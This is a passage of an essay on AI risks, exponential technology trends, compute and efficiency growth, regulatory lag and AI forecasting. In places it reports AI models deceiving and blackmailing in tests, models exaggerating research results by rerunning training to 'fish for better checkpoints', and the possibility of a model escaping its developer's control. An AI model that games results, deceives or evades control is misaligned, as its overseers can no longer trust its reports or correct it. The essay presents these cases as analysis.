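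He doesn't find this entirely reassuring. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game and that winning means eliminating all other players. His argument requires only that some of the strange behaviour AI picks up, whatever form it takes, is persistent, destructive and hard to control. That makes it harder to refute than the argument about power-seeking, but harder to act on, since testers don't know which strange behaviour to look for.

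Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September that AI could go very badly if people lose control of it or if it gives one person, company or country enormous power (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He called the route between these two dangers a "narrow middle path".

Protecting against one danger can worsen another. Powerful AI is easier to control if only a few well-guarded companies have it, but those companies then become more powerful. Kurzweil wants the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed", which would make tyranny less likely but would also help terrorists, whom Altman's list leaves out.

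### Speed or capability

Some of these dangers arise because technology is changing too fast for institutions and defences to keep up, while others would exist however slowly it arrived. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same technology taking a century to arrive. Much of the unemployment would disappear, because workers would retire and their children would train for other jobs, but a nanobot able to eat the biosphere would be just as destructive.

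Kurzweil complained to Congress that people who give warnings like Joy's imagine future dangers striking today's unprepared world, although defences will have improved by then too. He treats almost every danger as a matter of whether defences develop fast enough. This is a fair point about computer viruses, but it assumes that an adequate defence is possible and that someone will use the time available to build it.

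Altman likewise treats loss of control as a race, in which he wants safety techniques to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities". More time helps if researchers can find a way to control AI smarter than they are. If no such method exists, as Kurzweil half suspected in 2006, the danger comes from the capability itself, and more time only helps people find that out before they build such an AI.

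The danger that someone will use AI to seize power depends partly on how fast AI improves, because a faster trend makes the same head start a larger advantage. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a company six months behind the leader has AI that can manage tasks only about a third as long as the leader's AI can. At a doubling time of two years, it could manage tasks 84% as long. But a sufficiently powerful AI could help a dictator however quickly it was developed.

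| Danger | If the technology took a century to arrive | Speed or capability? | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Better defences, but one attacker could still be enough | Mostly capability | Hypothetical |
| Runaway nanotechnology | Just as destructive without a defence | Capability | Hypothetical |
| AI acting against its makers | More time to learn to control it, if anyone can | Speed, unless control is impossible | Early signs |
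| AI-assisted cyberattacks | More time to fix weaknesses | Mostly speed | Rising |
| Seizure of power | Smaller leads, but still a powerful weapon | Both | Hypothetical |
| Unemployment and concentrated wealth | Workers could adapt, but owners could still take most of the gains | Both | No mass unemployment |
| Indirect effects | More time for institutions to adapt | Mostly speed | Hard to measure |

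Slowing development helps mainly with dangers that come from the speed of development. If the capability itself is dangerous, somebody has to prevent it, restrict who gets it or have a defence ready. Slower development also doesn't change how fast a finished technology operates. An engineered virus that took twice as long to invent would spread just as quickly.

### What has appeared by late 2026

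The best evidence is on cyberattacks. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

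So far, the danger seems to come from speed. But the agency's last point is less reassuring than it sounds, because if defences keep stopping 99% of attacks while the number of attacks grows tenfold, ten times as many will succeed.

AI has also begun to act against its makers' wishes on a small scale. The deception and blackmail on Amodei's list are examples, and he writes that Anthropic has seen misaligned behaviour in tests of its own models. In 2026 an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, showed that such problems can also affect outside companies. These cases fall short of the persistent, coherent hostility that Amodei fears most, but they are evidence against the view that trained AI simply does as it is told.

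Kurzweil predicted in 2003 that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. That is easier to defend if "nanotechnology" covers anything with features smaller than 100 nanometres, which computer chips already had at the time. Grey goo requires something much more ambitious, a nanobot that can live off the natural environment, and nobody has built one.

The delay matters because nanobots were also supposed to defend against engineered viruses. In 2005 Kurzweil expected them to end the period of vulnerability to such attacks during the 2020s. Genetic engineering has kept improving without them, so the danger has arrived before the planned defence.

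### Spectacular dangers and present harms

Critics object that lists like these favour spectacular dangers over harms people already suffer. Honigmann complains that Kurzweil dismisses job losses by judging them over a timescale nobody lives on. Honigmann expects every technology in the book to initially create losers faster than it improves society as a whole. Kurzweil proposes only a "thoughtful re-evaluation of current regulations and policies" for 3D-printed guns that scanners can't detect.

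TIME published Kurzweil's extract on the same page as a video about faked recordings and attempts to mislead voters. One expert in the video had asked all the main commercial chatbots about US elections and found that every one gave some wrong information. Neither Kurzweil nor Altman includes harms like these in his list of dangers.

The usual reply is that the lists concentrate on irreversible harms. Courts can compensate a worker and officials can correct a false claim about polling stations, but nobody can reverse extinction. With an exponential trend, waiting for clear evidence of harm can also use up most of the time available to prevent it. Amodei's list is less open to the objection because it includes unemployment and inequality. He also criticises people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way and demand extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

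This is a good reason to work on the largest dangers, but it doesn't justify neglecting the others. Honigmann's better point is that political systems have not been getting exponentially better at dealing with the people who lose out from new technology. The same governments would have to handle engineered pandemics and superintelligent AI, probably with less time and less room for error, and they can only practice on present harms.

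## What keeps an exponential trend going and where it can be acted on

In most exponential technology trends, the inputs have been growing too, and people decide how fast they grow. This is easy to miss because the curve stays smooth for decades. Slowing a dangerous technology, or speeding up a protective one, requires changing at least one of its inputs.

### More researchers for every doubling

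The best measurements come from Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of some 40 chipmakers and equipment makers by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity must therefore have fallen 18-fold, or by half every ten years. Their most conservative count of researchers gives an 8-fold fall.

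Other fields look similar. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds none of this surprising, because today's researchers are doubling a chip that is already millions of times denser, so each of them adds far more components than a researcher in 1971 did. That is true, and Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But that is the question that matters for governance, because if exponential growth is getting harder, the trend depends on a growing supply of researchers.

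Suppose that chipmakers had stopped adding researchers in 1971 and that research gets harder only because chips get denser. On the figures above, the doubling time would have stretched from two years to four by about 1986 and to six by about 2001. Freezing an input can therefore slow a trend a great deal, but only gradually.

### The semiconductor roadmap

Chipmakers also had to coordinate. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and testing equipment from different companies at about the same time. A supplier wastes its money if it is ready three years early and holds up everyone else if it is three years late.

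In the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry began publishing a shared roadmap, which became international later in the decade. It listed, year by year for about the next 15 years, the specifications that each generation of chips would have to meet. It marked in red the ones nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where the trend was about to break. Moore's law became partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies planned their work assuming that everyone else would keep to it.

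The roadmap helped keep the trend on schedule, but it cannot have been essential, because the trend was more than 25 years old when the roadmap began. It also didn't limit the pace: early editions allowed three years for each generation of chips, but competition led companies to move to two in the late 1990s. The last international edition came out in 2016, when only a handful of companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

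The roadmap shows that fierce competitors can follow a common timetable for decades. But that timetable set a fast pace, which each company wanted anyway. If a timetable set a slow pace, each company would gain by moving faster than agreed.

### Does time or production make things cheaper?

Moore's law has a general form that applies to the cost of many technologies. If C₀ is the cost at the start and h is the time the cost takes to halve, the cost after time t is

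C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed a different rule after noticing that aircraft got cheaper as factories built more of them. In Wright's law, cost depends on Q, the total number of units anyone has ever made:

C(Q) = C₁ × Q^(−w)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how fast producers learn. Every doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a w of 0.32 means each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

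Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik tested Wright's law and Moore's law in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They used the data available at various past dates to forecast later costs for 62 technologies, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law was "not far behind", according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019).

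Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran similar tests of Moore's law on 53 technologies. They treated it as a random walk with drift, in which costs fall at a steady average rate but are also subject to random shocks. One formula described how forecast errors grow over time for all 53, so a forecaster can say how far off a prediction is likely to be. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

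The two rules are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production doubles every d years, then under Wright's law the cost halves every d/w years, which is Moore's law with h = d/w. Their predictions differ only when somebody changes how fast production grows.

Solar panels are the standard example of a technology that gets cheaper as more of it is made. Their price has fallen by roughly a fifth with each doubling of total production, so halving it takes about 3.1 doublings. That takes a little over nine years if total production doubles every three years, and a little over six if subsidies make it double every two. Under Moore's law, price falls at a fixed rate over time regardless of production, so the subsidies would not change the date.

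In 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity while panels were still very expensive. Demand soared, Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to meet it, and panels became cheap worldwide. This is one of the clearest cases of governments changing an exponential trend, though in this case they sped it up.

Cheaper panels also sell better, so falling prices are a cause of higher production as well as a result of it. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) separates the two effects using American military production in the Second World War, when the armed forces ordered what they needed with little regard to price. It attributes about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to the passage of time. A policy that changes production therefore probably changes the trend, but by less than Wright's law alone implies. Cutting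 production also changes the trend less than raising it does, because total past production never falls and producers keep most of what they have learned.

### What drives AI progress

AI developers can train a model with more compute (arithmetic operations) or improve algorithmic efficiency, which measures how well they use compute. If a model needs a third as much compute as last year's to reach the same capability, efficiency has tripled. Researchers produce these gains, and AI systems increasingly do some of the research.

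Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.5-fold, and multiplying the two gives about 5.2. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, better chips alone would still raise training compute, but it would take about four times as long to double.

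Compute is also the easiest input for a government to see. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and uses as much electricity as roughly a million American homes.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and AI models soon reach the top scores on the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain at two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Much of this gain may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic" a somewhat misleading name.

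### What a compute freeze would do

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, or the amount a developer would have needed for the same result with the old methods. If compute grows c-fold a year and efficiency e-fold, effective compute doubles every 12/log₂(c × e) months.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates of four- to fivefold a year for compute and use threefold for efficiency. With 4.5 and 3, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and doubles every 3.2 months. Now suppose governments freeze training compute. Efficiency still triples every year, so effective compute doubles every 7.6 months. The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure:

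| Yearly growth in efficiency | Doubling time if compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Doubling time if compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.8 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 3.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 2.5 months | 4.6 months |
| 10-fold | 2.2 months | 3.6 months |

The freeze does not stop growth in any of these cases. The table also assumes that efficiency would keep growing at the same rate during a freeze, which is doubtful for two reasons.

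Some improvements work much better with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that, in this research, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, much of what looks like a stream of new ideas comes from a couple of old ones that help more as compute grows, and a freeze on compute would end those gains too. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, so the last five powers of ten are extrapolation.

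Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. A limit on the largest training runs would not affect most experiments, but a limit on a company's total compute would also slow the search for better methods.

Nobody knows how much a cut in research compute would slow research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that halving research compute slows research to about 71% of its former pace, but that is a modelling choice. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure the relationship using data from four leading AI companies. One of its models implied that extra research labour can replace compute, while the other, which accounted for experiments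 growing along with frontier models, implied that the two are needed together.

### When AI does the research

A government can restrict chips and influence how many researchers a company hires. Recursive self-improvement could make both measures less effective, because AI systems would do more of the research that improves them. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that companies can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

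Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this loop could keep accelerating progress with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. It happens when

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Each term measures how strongly one thing responds to another. The paper sets the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate of this gain since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and rising.

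At 9% the product is about 0.6, so progress would gradually slow if outside inputs stopped growing. If the product were above 1, progress would keep speeding up even with training compute frozen.

The threshold is very uncertain. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year and the other figures are right, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which AI would already have passed. Tests show little sign of that. The think tank IFP reports that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a faster trend for its Mythos models. One explanation is that much of the measured efficiency gain comes from growing compute and not from research, in which case the return to research is lower than 2.1.

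Chan and colleagues also calculate that once AI does all of the research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided the returns to research held up and nothing else slowed it. The calculation uses published estimates of those returns between 1.2 and 1.9. Possible obstacles include shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and training runs that take three months or more.

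If AI systems did the research, limits on hiring would have little effect, but taking chips away would immediately reduce the number of automated researchers, because they run on chips. Freezing the number of chips would not hold back the research workforce, since every gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more or better researchers.

### How far the loop has gone

Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

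Finding new methods has proved harder to automate. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave each of two frontier models 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and asked it to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a human-invented technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, while Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

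Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check all such work, so it would save less time. Two newer models could not fully match the human paper even though they had probably seen it in training, so the difficulty was in carrying out a good idea as well as having one.

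This was one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. But other evidence supports the result. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In June, METR (2026) also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

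These findings are compatible with METR's later estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. A company can move much faster when AI writes its code and runs its experiments, even if people still choose the experiments. So governments can still slow AI by restricting compute, but it is unclear how long that will last, because the share of work that AI does alone has been rising within months.

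### The sceptics

Some critics have long expected exponential trends to end on their own. The physicist Theodore Modis argued in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) that such trends are the early parts of S-curves. He collected lists of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology, and found that an S-curve fitted them about as well as an exponential. If the S-curve was right, change was already near its fastest and major milestones would soon become rarer.

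Kurzweil attributes continued exponential growth to a chain of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over as the current one flattens. This has held for computing so far, but a past pattern cannot guarantee that the next technology will be ready in time. Modis's evidence also has problems, because the spacing of milestones depends heavily on which events historians consider important.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware is no use without software to match, and that writing software as capable as a person would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They thought people would still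 be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that software was improving exponentially too. He noted that better algorithms had made solving one planning problem 43,000 times faster in 15 years, while hardware had made it about 1,000 times faster. He also argued that the brain must have a fairly simple design, because the genome contains too little information to specify every connection, and that the brain repeats the same patterns many times and gets most of its detail from learning.

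Since then, developers have got around the obstacle that Allen and Greaves thought most serious by training large models on huge amounts of text and other data, without first working out how people think. This fits Kurzweil's point about learning, although he also expected detailed study of the brain to matter more than it has.

AI progress also hasn't flattened, as it would if it followed Modis's curve. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year. One input does show a hint of an S-curve. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of new AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

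The complexity brake is real. It closely resembles the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, which chipmakers overcame for decades by hiring ever more researchers. AI companies have been doing the same, and their staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year. They cannot keep hiring at that rate for long, so their progress will increasingly depend on money for chips and on whether AI can take over more of the research before it gets too hard.

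## Why laws tend to arrive late

Officials need legal authority to restrict chips, subsidise solar panels or test AI models, and legislatures usually take years to grant it. Regulatory lag is the gap between the speed of a technology and the speed of the law that governs it. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant call this "the pacing problem", a term unrelated to the pacing that Amodei proposes.

The lag builds up in stages. Somebody has to notice a harm and work out its cause. Legislators then agree on a draft and pass it, agencies write the detailed rules, companies get time to comply, and courts settle what the disputed words mean. The technology keeps changing throughout, so some technologies come under rules written for something else, and others under no specific rules.

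Courts can be just as slow. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it from starting up because they feared it would destroy the Earth. The court refused to issue an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

### Forty months in Brussels

If a law takes L months and a technology doubles every d months, the technology grows by this factor while the law is on its way:

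growth during the lag = 2^(L/d)

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. METR first estimated that AI time horizons were doubling about every seven months, which fairly describes those years. At that rate, time horizons grow about 50-fold in 40 months, or 5.7 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 2,200-fold, or 11 doublings. The second figure is so much larger because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor. To keep growth to 50-fold at the recent rate, the EU would have to take a law from proposal to entry into force in under 21 months.

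The European Commission's draft AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for, such as hiring or policing. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything, and legislators had to add a set of rules for general-purpose models.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices a year later. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The first of these duties will therefore apply 80 months after the Commission proposed them. The 16-month postponement alone allows 22-fold growth at the recent rate.

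These factors describe growth in the length of tasks AI can manage, and harm does not necessarily grow with it. A 50-fold increase between 2021 and 2024 does not mean that AI became 50 times as dangerous, or that the Act was 50 times out of date when it arrived. A hiring program that discriminates against women does about the same damage whether the best models can manage minute-long or week-long tasks. Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, may grow little until AI crosses some threshold and then grow enormously. The formula shows how much the technology can change during the lag, but lawmakers still have to work out which changes matter.

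### The Collingridge dilemma

Faster legislatures would not solve the whole problem, because a law can also come too early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, using what he called the "dilemma of control". While a technology is still easy to change, people don't know enough about its harmful effects to know what to change. By the time they do, control has become "extremely difficult", in Collingridge's words as quoted in *The Pacing Problem the Collingridge Dilemma Technological Determinism* (2018).

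Control gets harder because people build their lives and businesses around the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasises the groups that form around it and want to keep it as it is. By the time the damage from car exhaust was clear, for example, cities had grown up on the assumption that everyone could drive, and millions of voters owned cars.

Exponential growth shortens the time governments have between knowing enough to regulate a technology and being too late to do so. Suppose that a product's harms become visible once it has a million users, and that regulating it becomes politically impossible at 100 million, which is 6.6 doublings later. If the number of users doubles every two years, governments have 13 years to act. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they have two years, which is less than the EU needed to pass the AI Act.

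The growth that matters in this example is growth in use, which may be much slower than growth in capability. AI also differs from cars in that companies replace their models every few months. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) treats this as part of the problem, because models go through several generations before anyone formally identifies a fault. But rapid replacement also helps, since a regulator who misses one generation can still influence the next. The data centres, the companies' revenue, and the habits of people who rely on AI at work would be far harder to change.

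Collingridge advised responding to the dilemma by favouring technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon, but once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall the copies.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

Lawmakers could make up for some of the lag by writing rules for the technology they expect to exist when the rules take effect. That requires extrapolating an exponential trend, which people do poorly.

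Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on how people estimate exponential growth in 1975. In one example, they showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for its value five years later. The correct answer is about 22,000. In tests like this, two-thirds of participants often gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them first did not help.

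The participants did not simply draw straight lines. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives the formula that fitted their answers. If the true series grows as e^(bx), people behave as if it were

α × e^(βbx)

where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. They expect growth by a constant factor, but a factor that is much too small. A β of 0.2 is equivalent to believing that the doubling time is five times as long as it really is. After ten doublings, when the quantity has grown about a thousandfold, such a person expects it to have grown fourfold.

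The mistake also costs people money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that American households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences. Their data came from surveys that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 months, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who repays $1,200 in equal instalments might say 20%, but the annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower has the full $1,000 only for the first month. Stango and Zinman reported in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* that when the true rate was 50%, typical consumers guessed about 30 percentage points too low. Some of this error arises because people forget that the debt shrinks as they repay it, not because they misjudge exponential growth.

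In March 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, Schonger and Sele questioned 227 people for *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021). Nearly all were Swiss university students, and the study excluded anyone studying mathematics, science or engineering. Schonger and Sele described a country with 974 infections and asked participants to estimate, without calculators, how many it would have after 30 days. They gave half the participants the daily growth rate and the other half the equivalent doubling time.

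| Speed of spread | Correct answer | Median guess from the growth rate | Median guess from the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | About 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Doubling times are a much better way to explain a trend to a politician, but even with them, two-thirds of participants guessed too low for the faster epidemic. Knowing about the bias didn't prevent it either, since more than 80% of participants believed that most others had underestimated the growth.

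Schonger and Sele also asked how many infections the country would avoid by slowing the spread from the faster rate to the slower one. The correct answer is about 985,000. Most participants guessed far too low, and by more than their errors on the other two questions would predict. This matters for governing any exponential trend, because people who underestimate the growth will also underestimate what they gain by slowing it.

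People also underestimated exponential growth in other experiments. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended straight trends accurately but guessed too low on noisy exponential ones. In a 2020 experiment by Lammers and colleagues, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Americans estimated coronavirus case numbers for the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Lammers and colleagues also found that walking people through the arithmetic step by step reduced the error and increased support for social distancing.

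Most of these experiments tested quick intuitions. Legislators have advisers who can do the calculations, but intuition still influences which problems feel urgent enough to give to them. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of this research, cites evidence that even people with an advanced education in mathematics show the bias. *Is my visualization better than yours?* states that both government officials and the public misjudged the growth of the pandemic.

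### The forecasting record

People who forecast AI professionally have also mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the previous 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

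Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would reach an 80% time horizon of three hours, meaning it could complete tasks that take people three hours with 80% reliability. It reached that level in April.

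Todd admits to a version of the mistake seen in the experiments. He had not fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He also gives a reason unrelated to bias. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Those guesses were reasonable given the uncertainty, but they were still too low. Because the same acceleration affected everyone's forecasts, the many misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens.

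Some forecasts instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a leading test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

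A lawmaker who had planned for the experts' median forecast would have been unprepared, while one who had planned for the *AI 2027* scenario would have been early by months. Being early seems the better mistake if the rule is easy to postpone, but it is much worse if the rule shuts down useful work to prevent a danger that never comes. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. They underestimated AI's capabilities more than its economic effects.

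### When slow law is good enough

Existing laws can apply to a new technology before legislatures pass any specific to it, which accounts of regulatory lag usually leave out. Fraud is illegal whether the fraudster uses a letter or a chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this using ordinary negligence rules, without needing an AI law.

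General laws like this cover a great deal, but liability mostly applies after the damage is done. It deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay, and a catastrophe could cause far more damage than that. The harm also has to be traceable to someone, which is harder when a criminal has used an anonymous copy of a freely available model.

Governments can also act quickly when they are frightened enough. In March 2020, many closed schools and borders within days. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT four months after its release, and the service returned about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. So the speed of law depends heavily on whether officials already have the powers they need. But emergency action usually starts once the harm is obvious, and with an exponential trend that delay can make the harm much greater. If infections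 double every three days, waiting two weeks for certainty means about 25 times as many infections.

Legislatures are also slow on purpose. Consultations, committee stages and second chambers give people time to spot mistakes and make it harder for a temporary majority to pass something foolish. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that detailed early rules risk "freezing early assumptions into law". They also cite the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the companies it regulates, because those companies care more about the details than voters do.

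The EU AI Act suggests that delay can improve a law. If the EU had quickly passed the draft proposed in April 2021, the law would have had no suitable category for ChatGPT. The 40 months between the proposal and the Act's entry into force made it late but also better. Rules designed to be updated faster might avoid some of this trade-off, though someone would still have to know what to change.

### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

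The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for patience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the much slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Electric motors, for example, took decades to transform factories because owners got the full benefit only after redesigning the buildings and retraining the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On their view, most of AI's effects come from its use, so a rapid rise in capability need not cause an equally rapid rise in harm, and governments have time to respond.

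The evidence from ordinary workplaces mostly supports them. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. About a quarter of American businesses were using AI four years after ChatGPT came out, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Adoption has been faster than it was for electric motors, but much slower than a doubling every few months.

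Spending has grown faster. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. A minority of heavy users can evidently adopt AI very quickly even while the average business adopts it slowly. This weakens the case for relying on slow adoption to keep Collingridge's window open, because companies with that much revenue can afford to lobby long before most workers use their products every day.

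Some dangers don't depend on general adoption. AI companies use their own models almost immediately, so a model could escape its developer's control inside the company before any customer has used it. One criminal group with a capable model can also do harm before most businesses have adopted the technology. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency reported in November took about three months.

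Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, and that the best protection is often in the systems an attacker has to get through. The agency's finding that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of these attacks supports them. But good practice has to spread through the same organisations that are slow to adopt everything else. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old software will be late with its defences for the same reasons it was late with AI.

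## The argument that nobody can steer the trend

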